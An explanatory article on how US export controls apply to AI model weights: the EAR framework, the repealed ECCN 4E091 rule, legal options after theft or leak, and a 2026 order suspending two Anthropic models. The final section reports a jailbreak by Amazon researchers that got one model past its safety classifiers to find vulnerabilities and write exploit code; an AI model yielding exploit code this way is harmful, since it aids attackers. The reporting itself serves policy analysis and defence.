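# United States export controls on AI model weights after theft or leak

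## How United States export law works, and where model weights fit

United States export controls are federal rules on what people may send out of the country or share with foreigners. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the controls on dual-use items, which are civilian goods, software and know-how that also have military or weapons uses. In January 2025 BIS extended those controls to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model on suitable hardware. Export law can forbid a developer to send weights abroad from its servers, but its use is much less obvious once a foreign group has stolen a copy or somebody has posted the file online.

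### Why nobody can recall a copy

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the rule that first controlled model weights, explains what they are. A developer first designs an architecture, which is an arrangement of mathematical operations, and writes it in code. At that stage the program's output is close to meaningless. During training, the program processes large quantities of data while an algorithm evaluates the results and adjusts the numbers that set how heavily each operation counts. The final values of those numbers are the weights, and they contain most of what the developer paid for. Architectures and supporting code are often public, or engineers can reconstruct them more easily than they could train new weights, so someone who steals the weights has most of the product.

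Ordinary customers never receive the model weights. They send requests to the developer's machines, so the developer can refuse a request, close an account or quickly fix a weakness. The developer can't do any of this with a copy running in someone else's data centre, and the new holder can also retrain the model for other purposes. BIS justified its 2025 rule partly by citing intelligence and homeland security assessments that advanced models could help non-experts build chemical or biological weapons and could support serious cyberattacks.

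Stolen weights are hard to recover because they are easy to copy. Copying a file leaves the original where it was, so the victim may not notice the theft, and the copy works exactly as well as the original. BIS wrote that weights taken by an intruder "can be copied and sent anywhere in the world instantaneously". Even if investigators seize a disk or the thief promises to delete the file, nobody can show that no other copies exist.

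The harm depends a good deal on who ends up with the weights. In a private theft, one group abroad holds them and has reasons to keep them to itself, because an exclusive model is worth more and publicity invites a response. Investigators have a particular organisation to look for, and that organisation needs computers, staff and suppliers. In a public leak, anyone can download the weights from a website or file-sharing network, and there is no list of who has them. A theft can become a leak at any time, through malice or carelessness, and this cannot be undone. A leak may also change the legal position, because the export regulations do not apply to published information and software.

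### The statute, the agency and the regulations

Three federal departments are mainly responsible for restricting trade for security reasons. The Treasury freezes assets and runs trade sanctions, the State Department licenses weapons exports, and the Commerce Department controls commercial items that could be put to military use (Cremean, 2025, *AI Export Controls*). Commerce's main authority is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). According to GAO, the audit office of Congress, the act authorises Commerce to keep a list of controlled items, require licences to export them, investigate violations and enforce the controls. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and its list is called the Commerce Control List.

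Under *Part 736* of the EAR, BIS's chapter on prohibitions, a person may go ahead with a transaction without a licence unless the regulations affirmatively require one. Much of an export lawyer's work is finding out whether any provision requires one.

### The lawyer's questions

BIS's *Part 732*, a guide to using the regulations, bases the inquiry on five facts about the transaction: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they are involved in. Howard University's *Export Control Decision Tree* (2026) presents the same reasoning as a flow chart.

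Under BIS's *Part 734*, everything inside the United States is subject to the EAR, with some exclusions, and so is every US-origin item anywhere in the world. Weights trained by an American company in the United States therefore remain subject to the EAR on a server in any country, and the natural reading is that copies do too. Some foreign-made items are also covered, either because they contain more than a set share of controlled US content or because they were made using certain US technology or equipment. An item that is subject to the EAR is within BIS's jurisdiction but does not necessarily require a licence.

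**How is it classified?** The exporter looks for the item on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has an export control classification number (ECCN). Exporters may classify items themselves or ask BIS for a ruling, but an exporter who misclassifies an item still needs any licence that the correct classification requires. Anything subject to the EAR that no entry describes is EAR99, and this applies to model weights too. BIS created an entry for the most heavily trained closed-weight models, ECCN 4E091, in a January 2025 rule, which it has since formally repealed (Gayed, 2026, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*).

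Whether an export needs a licence depends partly on its destination. Each entry on the control list gives reasons for control, such as national security or missile technology. The exporter finds those reasons on a chart of countries, where an X beside the destination means the shipment needs a licence. The chart does not apply to EAR99 items, which can go to most countries without a licence. Separate rules apply to embargoed countries such as Iran and North Korea.

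**Who will receive it, and for what use?** Depending on the recipient and use, a company may need a licence to export even an EAR99 item, such as an ordinary program going to a prohibited laboratory. The regulations contain ten general prohibitions. The first three depend mainly on an item's classification and destination, while the other seven concern conduct and also cover unlisted items. These seven include bans on dealing with people who have lost their export privileges, on knowingly supplying a prohibited user, and on supplying a prohibited use such as a weapons programme.

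Licence exceptions let an exporter proceed without applying for a licence if the transaction meets stated conditions. They generally apply only to the first three prohibitions. An exporter who needs a licence and qualifies for no exception must apply and wait for a decision.

### When a theft is an export

"Export" covers more than shipping, and related terms matter as much once a file is abroad. The table summarises BIS's definitions. Its examples assume that the weights are subject to the EAR and count as "technology", roughly the information needed to develop, make or use something.

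| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Export | Sending or taking an item out of the United States in any manner | An intruder abroad downloads weights from a server in Oregon |
| Reexport | Sending an item subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another | The intruder moves a copy to a data centre in a third country |
| In-country transfer | A change of end user or end use within one foreign country | The intruder gives a copy to a company across town |
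| Deemed export | Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States | A laboratory in California gives the file to a visiting engineer |

A deemed export counts as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The rule does not cover US citizens, permanent residents or people with protected status, which includes many refugees, according to BIS's *Deemed Exports*. The definition also excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, and it is unclear whether that exclusion covers weights. The 2025 rule described AI models as software programs, yet BIS classified the weights in the "E" group, which is for technology. A file of numbers resembles neither a technical manual nor a conventional program. This ambiguity hardly mattered while weights had a dedicated entry on the list, but without one a defendant would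 have some room to argue about which provisions apply.

The definition of export does not depend on the owner's consent. Under BIS rules, anyone who uses a password or similar "access information" to release technology or software to himself needs authorisation "to the same extent" as an exporter sending it to him. On paper, then, a hacker who obtains technology or software this way is an unlicensed exporter if sending it to him would have required a licence.

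The phrase "to the same extent" also limits the rule. If the developer could have sent the same file to the same person without a licence, the hacker did not need one either. If the weights are EAR99 and the thief lives in a country with no embargo, appears on no list and plans no prohibited use, he has very probably committed computer crime and stolen a trade secret, but it is hard to identify an export violation. BIS can use some of its quickest powers only if a violation has occurred or is about to occur. Its options in the week after a theft can therefore depend on whether it had already classified the model.

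Sending or storing unclassified technology or software is not an export if strong end-to-end encryption protects it and nobody intentionally stores it in a country under a US arms embargo, a group that includes China. A developer can therefore move encrypted files between many foreign data centres without exporting anything. Handing over the decryption keys, knowing that this will release the contents without a required authorisation, needs the same authorisation as handing over the contents.

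### What a violator risks

The criminal maximum under ECRA is 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for each violation, according to BIS's *Penalties*. BIS can also impose a civil fine of up to $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The $374,474 figure dates from January 2025 and still applies. Agencies kept their old maximums for 2026 because a government shutdown stopped publication of the price data used for the yearly increase, according to Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026* (2026).

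For a large seller of physical goods, the second half of the civil penalty formula, twice the transaction value, produces the larger fine. The Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls* quotes Peters, a BIS official, on a $252 million settlement with the equipment maker Applied Materials, which Peters called the statutory maximum. At twice the transaction value, that implies about $126 million of unlawful sales. Peters still thought the limits were too low. The U.S. Senate's *A Bill To amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018* would raise the base amount in the statute from $300,000 to $1.2 million and the multiplier from two to four. It is not obvious how either multiplier would apply to stolen weights, because a thief pays nothing for them and a court would have to decide what the "transaction" was worth.

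BIS can also take away a violator's export privileges. The order bars that person from taking part in transactions subject to the EAR, and bars everyone else from joining them in such transactions. After certain criminal convictions, the bar can last ten years. These crimes include some espionage offences, so a convicted spy could lose export privileges even if prosecutors never proved an export violation.

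### Why the system is preventive

Every step described so far depends on the exporter's cooperation. The exporter classifies the item, checks the customer, keeps the records and files the application. Companies cooperate because they want to keep trading and because their American offices, bank accounts and executives are within reach of American courts. Where BIS requires a licence, it can set conditions before anything moves. The 2025 rule, for example, tied the storage of the most advanced weights abroad to security measures, to make theft harder.

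A thief does not apply for an export license. If he works for a foreign intelligence service, or lives where the local government will not extradite him, the threat of 20 years in an American prison will probably do little to deter him. BIS has authority to investigate outside the United States, but its regulations commit its officials to act, as far as possible, consistently with the laws of the host country. BIS can work within that limit in an allied country, but its authority is of very little use in a country whose government ordered the theft.

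Export law can still have a role after a theft because the companies a thief deals with may be unable to ignore BIS, even if he does. He might rent servers from a cloud provider with American customers, or buy chips from a distributor that depends on American suppliers. Those businesses ask for permission and fear fines. Most of what BIS can attempt after a loss depends on these businesses' compliance, and its effect on the thief depends on how badly he needs them.

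### Three aims, and the instruments for them

After model weights are stolen or leaked, a government can still have three goals. Each case has to be judged against each goal separately, because a measure may achieve one and do nothing for the others.

The most urgent goal is to stop further copying. After a private theft, this is worth a serious attempt, since the file may exist in only a few places and the holder may want to keep it scarce. After a leak, the best realistic result is a slower spread, because a website can remove the file but everyone who has already downloaded it keeps it. Time is short in both cases because copying a file takes far less time than drafting an order.

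The government can also try to deny the holder the computers needed to run the weights. Computers, unlike files, are scarce and hard to duplicate. Whether denying access works depends on how much computing power the model needs, how much the holder already has, and whether the government knows who the holder is. BIS can tell suppliers to refuse a named company, but it cannot cut off thousands of anonymous downloaders without also cutting off many innocent customers.

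The remaining aim is to punish those responsible or deter the next attempt. Punishment does not recover the weights, and it may come years later. A criminal conviction can also punish without deterring anyone. Punishment can still be worthwhile if other would-be thieves, or the firms that might help them, have something to lose in the United States.

The available instruments are these:

- A new entry on the Commerce Control List, which lets BIS require licences for a whole class of items.
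- An is-informed letter, a notice telling one company that it now needs a licence for specified exports, which the government does not make public, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains.
- The Entity List, a public list of foreign parties to whom exporters may not send specified items without a licence.
- The foreign direct product rule, which brings foreign-made items under the EAR because their makers used US technology or equipment.
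- The control on remote computing, in force since November 19, 2026, which requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China and other arms-embargoed countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).
- The restrictions on US persons, which forbid Americans to support certain weapons and military-intelligence work even when the items involved are outside the EAR.
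- A temporary denial order, which cuts a named party off from items subject to the EAR without a prior hearing.
- General Prohibition 10, the ban on dealing in an item while knowing of a past or coming export violation that involves it.
- Prosecution, civil fines and the loss of export privileges.

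## The January 2025 control on model weights and its withdrawal

BIS has put model weights on the Commerce Control List once, and it never enforced the entry. The entry, ECCN 4E091, was a small part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which mainly concerned chips. The Biden administration issued the rule in its final days (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, 2025). For chips, the rule sorted countries into three tiers, which Kirkland & Ellis (2025) called increased, lower and restricted access. The provisions on weights fill only a few pages, but they remain BIS's fullest attempt to decide which weights to control, who may hold them and what legal status a copy has abroad.

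### What the entry covered

The entry covered the "parameters" of an AI model trained with 10^26 or more "operations". BIS defined parameters as any values learned during training, so the entry covered the weights but not the architecture, the code or the training data. Operations are the individual mathematical steps of training. BIS counted those in the original training run and in any later training, such as fine-tuning a finished model for a particular purpose, but not those used to collect and prepare the data.

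BIS chose to count training operations because it wanted a proxy for a model's ability that developers could calculate. Developers of large models set a budget of operations before training starts, and for a given architecture, more operations generally produce a better model. BIS acknowledged that better measures might emerge and said it would consider them.

BIS set the threshold at 10^26 because it thought a control on smaller models would achieve nothing, since companies already stored them all over the world and foreign developers had their own. Government experts expected the next generation of models, at about 10^26, to make dangerous activities significantly easier. The threshold therefore reflects roughly where the best models stood in January 2025, not a measured point at which a model becomes dangerous.

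### Counting the operations

BIS explained the count with a worked example. Take one layer of a network, with I inputs and O outputs, in which every input connects to every output. It has N = I × O weights. When a piece of training data passes through, each weight needs one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. The program then works backwards to find out how each weight should change, at a cost of 4N. Each piece of data therefore takes 6N operations, and D pieces take 6ND. For a language model, which reads text in fragments called tokens, this gives the usual estimate:

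operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

| Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Below the threshold |
| 405 billion | 41.2 trillion | 1.0 × 10^26 | At the threshold |
| 500 billion | 40 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | Above |
| 1 trillion, of which 50 billion work on each token | 40 trillion | 1.2 × 10^25 | Far below |

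The bottom row describes a common design in which only some of the weights are used for each token. The idle weights add almost no operations, so the estimate should use 50 billion parameters rather than a trillion. That model has twice as many weights as the 500-billion-parameter model above it but a tenth of the operations, so the entry would not have covered it even if it were just as capable.

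The measure would also have been hard for investigators to apply to a stolen model. Anyone holding the file can count the model's parameters, but the file does not record how many tokens the developer trained it on. To prove that the model was above the threshold, BIS would have needed the victim's training records or a classification made before the theft.

Another note covered models trained on other models' output. If more than ten percent of the training operations used unpublished data from a single model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate that data to the new model's total. If the generating model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train it too. Suppose a company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, and a fifth of them use unpublished text from an older model, which has unpublished weights and took 6 × 10^25 operations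 to train. Neither model reaches the threshold alone, but under the note the new model's total is at least 1.5 × 10^26, so it needs a licence.

### Published models and their descendants

The entry applied only to closed-weight models. BIS knew of no published model trained with more than 10^26 operations and believed that the best closed models were more advanced than the best open ones. It judged that the benefits of open publication outweighed the risks for the time being, and promised to keep monitoring the matter.

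Anyone may download a published model and train it further, so BIS also had to decide when the result became a new, controlled model. The entry allowed additional training of up to 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of a reference amount, whichever was higher. The preamble, the explanatory text before the regulations, gives the fixed figure as 2 × 10^25, but the entry is the binding text. The entry describes the reference amount as "the training 'operations' defined in Note 2", but it has two notes with that number, one defining operations in general and the other concerning the best published model. On either reading, the percentage limit exceeds the fixed one only when the reference amount is above 10^26, because a quarter of 10^26 is 2.5 × 10^25. Someone fine-tuning a published model trained with 3.8 × 10^25 operations could therefore have added up to about two-thirds of its original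 training without the result becoming controlled.

The other Note 2 exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than a developer using the best published methods would need to match the most advanced published model on widely used benchmarks. Each strong open release could therefore have raised the threshold and exempted more closed models. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model when a better one was free. To determine whether a model was exempt, exporters could rely on published guidance or technical opinions from the government, or ask BIS for a ruling.

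If a thief's upload counts as publication, which is disputed, the entry would no longer cover the leaked weights, and it might also stop covering every less capable closed model. BIS did not address this. In the security guidelines for approved data centres it protected only "intentional publication", but in the entry it used the regulations' ordinary definition of "published", without the word "intentional".

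### Who needed a licence

Section 742.6(a)(13) of the regulations required a licence to export, reexport or transfer these weights to or within any country, including Britain and Canada. Foreign customers could still send requests to a model on the developer's servers, because BIS placed no new restriction on such access.

A developer headquartered in the United States or a listed allied country needed no licence under this provision to show the weights to a foreign engineer inside the United States, as long as the engineer was a permanent regular employee. The exemption did not cover an engineer taking a copy to their home country, which would have been an ordinary export.

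The only licence exception, called Artificial Intelligence Authorization, covered companies with headquarters in the United States or in any of 18 other countries and territories: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. These companies could receive weights without a licence, even at a site in an unlisted country, unless the site was in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. An American company could therefore have kept its weights in its own data centre in Brazil, but a Brazilian company would have needed a licence to receive them there.

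Storage had to meet security conditions aimed at theft by insiders and over network connections. The operator had to keep the weights on dedicated devices, vet staff, run a programme against insider threats and pass an outside audit every year. It also had to limit how fast data could leave through any connection with access to the weights. If the permitted rate would let an intruder extract the weights within six months, the connection had to be a narrow, well-defined interface. A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, fills about a terabyte, and a thief could remove that in six months at roughly 63 kilobytes a second, much slower than an ordinary home connection. These conditions had a later compliance date than the rest of the rule, January 15, 2026, and BIS had abandoned the rule by then.

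For companies that did have to apply, BIS described its review policy in three places, and the descriptions conflict. In one part of the preamble, every application faces a presumption of denial, meaning that BIS starts with a strong bias toward refusal that the applicant must overcome. A later part applies that presumption only to destinations outside the allied list and presumes approval for those on it.

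The regulation, section 742.6(b)(14), follows neither version. It presumes denial for any end user whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, is outside the listed countries, and sets no presumption for other end users. The regulation's text prevails because it is clear, and a preamble can only help to interpret an unclear regulation. The difference would have mattered to the Paris subsidiary of a company headquartered in the Gulf, for example. France is on the allied list, so the later preamble passage points to approval, but the parent's headquarters is outside the listed countries, so the regulation presumes denial.

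### Weights trained abroad and rented computers

BIS extended the control beyond American weights to those that foreign developers train on chips made with American technology, using a new foreign direct product rule in section 734.9(l). Such rules were written for factories, and BIS adapted the idea to data centres by treating the data centre as the "plant", its chips and servers as "major components", and the weights as the product. If those components were subject to the EAR and fell within specified chip and computer entries, weights above the threshold were also subject to the EAR, wherever they went. BIS applied the same licence requirements to them as to American weights.

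The rule also covered foreign weights modified by fine-tuning or by quantization, which stores the numbers less precisely to shrink the file. BIS added that a foreign model already covered would remain so even if its later training was done on other chips. It is less clear how the rule would have applied to an American model that a thief retrained entirely on Chinese chips. BIS would presumably have argued that the result was still the American item in altered form. The thief could have replied that it was a new foreign product made without any of the listed equipment.

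BIS gave companies that rent out computers a warning instead of a new licence requirement. Its published "red flags" are signs that a transaction may lead to a violation and that the exporter should ask questions. Red flag 28 concerned a provider helping to train a model above the threshold for a customer that had its headquarters, or its parent's headquarters, in a country outside the allied list. Once training finished, the customer might send the weights home without a licence, and the provider might have aided and abetted the violation. The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the model and, if so, apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one.

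National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* describes the red flag as a presumption that in effect restricted cloud services to Chinese AI developers. The red flag's wording is milder, since a provider could go ahead after asking and receiving a credible answer. The article is right, though, that the red flag addressed a gap in the chip controls, which let a Chinese company rent computers it could not buy. The gap seemed to reopen when BIS dropped the rule and to stay open until the remote computing provisions of November 2026.

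Red flag 28 had a more basic limit against thieves, because it dealt with training. A group that had stolen finished weights might only want to rent servers to run them. The red flag did not cover that use, and BIS's guidelines for approved data centres expressly allowed the centres to rent out computers for running models. A provider would have had reason for suspicion only if the group started retraining the stolen copy.

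### What the control would have added after a theft

Suppose intruders in a country not under a US embargo copy the weights of the model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations from a server in Oregon. They need an export licence only if the developer would have needed one to send the weights to that country, so if the weights are unlisted, the theft may break no export rule. Under ECCN 4E091, both the developer and the intruders would have needed a licence. The theft itself would have been an unlicensed export, and each later reexport or transfer would have been a further violation.

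The control's most useful contribution after a theft would have been that a licence requirement was already in force when the developer discovered the intrusion, so officials would not have had to write a rule after the weights were gone. Prosecutors would still have had to identify a suspect and bring them before a court. They would also have had to prove that the control covered the stolen weights, which a defence lawyer could have disputed because the threshold for coverage changed over time.

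The control would have had more effect on other companies. A firm with no part in the theft would still have needed a licence to reexport or transfer the file. Since the theft was itself a violation, General Prohibition 10 could have applied even to a data centre that only stored the copy, if it knew of the theft. BIS could have written to tell the operator what the file was, leaving it to decide whether keeping one customer was worth the risk. An operator with American suppliers would probably have deleted the file, but one that answered to the government behind the theft would probably have ignored the letter.

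The note on machine-generated data might have covered more than BIS intended. A thief can use a stolen model to write training material for a smaller one, a technique called distillation, and then discard the stolen file. Under the note, if more than a tenth of the new model's training used such material, the operations that went into the stolen model counted toward the new model's total. The new model's weights would then have fallen within ECCN 4E091, even if they included none of the stolen weights, and would also have been subject to the EAR if the thief had trained the model on covered chips. Proving where the training material came from would have been very hard.

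The developer would probably not have been liable simply for being hacked. The licence requirement applies to whoever exports, reexports or transfers the weights, and a hacked company has done none of those things. The 2025 rule did not treat poor security as an export. BIS's rule on stolen passwords likewise puts the duty to obtain authorisation on the person who uses them.

A developer that relied on the licence exception to keep weights abroad had no valid authorisation for sending them there if the foreign site did not meet the security conditions. A theft could have exposed that violation, but the violation would have existed without it. A developer that kept its weights in the United States and sought no special status from BIS did not have to meet any BIS security standard for them. BIS required approved data centre operators to report within 30 days any chips lost or stolen in transit,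 but it set no such deadline for stolen weights. The omission is surprising because BIS justified the rule partly by the danger of theft.

### From publication to repeal

The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, and appeared in the Federal Register two days later. Exporters had until May 15 to comply with most of it. BIS issued it without first taking public comment, as the export control statute allows, and invited comments afterwards. The Federal Register's record of the rule lists 67 comments and links to a planned rescission in the government's regulatory agenda (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

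On May 13, two days before the compliance date, the Trump administration announced that it was abandoning the rule. According to Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS had announced that it intended to rescind the rule, with a formal notice to follow, and Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler had told BIS not to enforce it in the meantime. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reported less precisely that the department had rescinded the rule.

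The instruction to staff did not repeal the regulation, and the formal notice came eighteen months later. According to Morrison Foerster, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed the notice on November 16, 2026, as part of a larger rule on chips, and it took effect on November 19. That rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), states that the AI Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced" and that BIS was now formalising its May 2025 decision.

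ECCN 4E091 remained in the regulations during those eighteen months, so a thief who took weights above the threshold was formally exporting without a licence. Any defendant would have argued that the government had publicly disowned the requirement before anyone had to comply with it. Nobody brought a case, so no court had to decide whether that defence was sufficient.

### The argument over the rule

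The government said it was withdrawing the rule because the rule would have "stifled American innovation", burdened companies with regulatory requirements and damaged relations with other countries, Nextgov reported. The diplomatic complaint is easy to understand, because the allied list left out Poland and Portugal, both NATO members, as well as Switzerland, Israel, India and Singapore. A Polish company that wanted to hold advanced American weights would have faced the same presumption of denial as a Chinese one.

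Companies also had practical reasons to object. A developer that wanted to serve customers from a foreign data centre had to meet a demanding federal security standard, which included a ban on windows in the server area. A developer that wanted to sell weights to a bank in Warsaw, to run on the bank's own machines, would probably have been refused a licence. Yet the bank could download a published model from any country, including China, without BIS's permission. A strict control on closed American weights could therefore push some buyers towards foreign open ones. The operation count also did not measure a model's capabilities, so a company might need a licence for an inefficiently trained model but not for a more efficient and more dangerous one.

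BIS had defended the control in the rule itself, arguing that it covered only the most advanced models and did not restrict published weights or online access. It expected the whole rule, including the chip controls, to add about 800 filings. It also argued that weights justify more caution than other exports because a single diversion can be permanent, since a terrorist group that obtained an advanced model could keep all of the model's abilities indefinitely. On this view, preventing an irreversible diversion justifies losing some sales.

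The objections are much stronger against the chip provisions than against the control on weights. Chips are a large export business, and quotas on them affected many governments directly. Developers rarely transfer advanced weights to others, as BIS observed, so a licence requirement would have placed little burden on most of them. The 10^26 threshold would have needed regular revision, and the allied list was hard to defend, but neither problem required BIS to abandon the classification for weights altogether. BIS could have dropped the chip quotas, lengthened the list and kept the classification, mainly so that a licence requirement would be in place if somebody stole a model.

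The guidance BIS issued in May 2025 did not replace the withdrawn control on model weights. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* lists three documents that accompanied the announcement, all about hardware: a policy statement on chips used to train AI models, advice on preventing the diversion of chips, and guidance on how General Prohibition 10 applies to advanced Chinese chips.

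### Controls that still reach unlisted weights

Weights that no longer have their own entry generally count as EAR99, so most transfers need no licence. The exceptions depend on where the weights go, who receives them and how the recipient uses them.

The missing entry matters much less if hackers in Cuba, North Korea or Iran steal the weights. Sending almost anything subject to the EAR to Cuba or North Korea requires a licence, and the Treasury runs most of the embargo on Iran. Many of the chip rules apply to China because of the US arms embargo, but there is no general ban on sending EAR99 items there.

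If the thief is already on the Entity List, sending him the weights will usually require a licence, because most listings cover every item subject to the EAR. Listing him after the theft restricts what others may later send him, but it cannot make the original theft an export violation. The government also needs a name to list, and a hacking group may be known only by its methods.

**Use.** Part 744 of the EAR contains what lawyers call catch-all controls, which require licences for items on no list when the exporter knows of a forbidden use. When BIS withdrew the Diffusion Rule, it emphasised these controls in its new policy on chips, as Reed Smith noted. Three kinds of use matter most for weights:

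- Weapons of mass destruction and missiles. The controls on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons can reach any item subject to the EAR, so a thief who takes a model to help design a pathogen for use as a weapon commits an export violation even if the model is unclassified.
- Military intelligence. This control also reaches unlisted items when they are for military-intelligence bodies in certain countries, including China and Russia. It is probably the best fit for a theft by a foreign military's intelligence service.
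- Other military use. For China, this control has been narrower than its name suggests, because it has applied to a set list of items, and weights without an entry are unlikely to be on it. For Russia it is much broader.

The use controls depend on knowledge, which the regulations define to include awareness that something is highly probable. A thief normally knows what he wants a model for, but this is hard to prove. A centrifuge part's design suggests its purpose, whereas the same weights can be used to write software, answer medical questions or plan an attack, so possession alone does not show which use the thief intends. In the days after a theft, investigators may know little more than that a file has gone to a server in another country. That could have been enough to establish a violation under ECCN 4E091, but the catch-all controls would also require evidence about the recipients.

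BIS can also cover unlisted weights by sending a developer an is-informed letter, which imposes a licence requirement on named models before any weights are stolen or leaked. BIS needs neither a new control-list entry nor proof of what a thief intends to do this.

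## The June 2026 order that shut down two Anthropic models

In June 2026, BIS sent an is-informed letter to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Within hours, Anthropic had switched off its two most capable models for every customer in the world. This was the first time the government had used export controls to cut off access to an AI model. Although no weights had been stolen, the government was worried about what foreigners might do with the models while Anthropic was still hosting them.

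### Eighteen days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both run on the same underlying model but have different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5, the version for the general public, came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that look like hacking attempts. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

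The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company needed a licence before exporting, reexporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located", according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered foreign citizens on Anthropic's own staff but not American users, so in principle Anthropic could have kept serving those users. But the requirement took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that night. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* repeats a claim, from a source familiar with Anthropic, that officials gave the company 90 minutes.

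Many people who lost access had nothing to do with the government's concern. The UK's AI Security Institute, a public body that tests advanced models, was evaluating the two models when they were shut down, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the US government to lift the restrictions.

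Lutnick eased the restrictions two weeks later. In a letter of June 26 he exempted Mythos 5, but only for organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. The annex named more than 100 US institutions, including companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 remained shut down. On June 30 a third letter ended the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic began restoring public access to Fable 5 the next day.

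### What Amazon found, and what Anthropic changed

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had jailbroken Fable 5, bypassing its safeguards so that it identified several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the shutdown, describes the technique as little more than asking the model to read a specific codebase and fix what was wrong with it.

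The government considered the jailbreak much more serious. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said it gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. In this account, the company refused and the export control was a last resort. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents this account alongside Anthropic's. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) also mentions reported requests that Anthropic withdraw Fable voluntarily. But the source quoted by IBTimes UK said the company had received no earlier warning of a national security threat. The accounts are consistent if officials made the requests by telephone that same Friday, when the administration contacted the company, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models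 being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). A person close to Anthropic also told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 before its release and had approved it.

Anthropic's main objection was that the jailbreak gave nobody a new ability. When it ran the same tasks on less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, they found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could also reproduce the exploit demonstration, even Haiku 4.5, one of its own weaker models. If so, the order denied foreigners an ability they could already get from other models. The company added that no developer can make a model immune to jailbreaks, so recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop every developer from releasing any.

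These tests address the Amazon report better than they address the fear behind the order. Fable 5 contains the same model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. A narrow jailbreak might be a step towards one that exposed the rest of those abilities. Anthropic replied that nobody had found such a universal jailbreak in thousands of hours of testing, though it expected that somebody eventually would.

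Before Lutnick lifted the controls, Anthropic trained a new classifier with the government's help. It blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases, and the blocked requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic promised to give the government early access to models that substantially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It also promised to report significant jailbreaks, set aside computing power for government research, and work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is.

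In under three weeks, the Commerce Department used a licence requirement to obtain a fix to a product and commitments about future products, though no regulation required the fix or the commitments. It then dropped the licence requirement.

### How one letter creates a licence requirement

An is-informed letter binds a company as soon as the company receives it, and BIS does not have to publish a proposal or wait for comments first. According to Just Security, Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, and the letters often preceded public restrictions on the same parties.

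Lutnick signed the Anthropic letter himself. It allowed the company to apply for an individual licence through BIS's online portal, citing the letter. The requirement would last until BIS changed or withdrew it in another letter, according to Cyber Security News's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Failure to comply would bring "prompt criminal and civil penalties". Applying for licences one foreign customer at a time was clearly impractical for a service with hundreds of millions of users, so the two sides negotiated instead.

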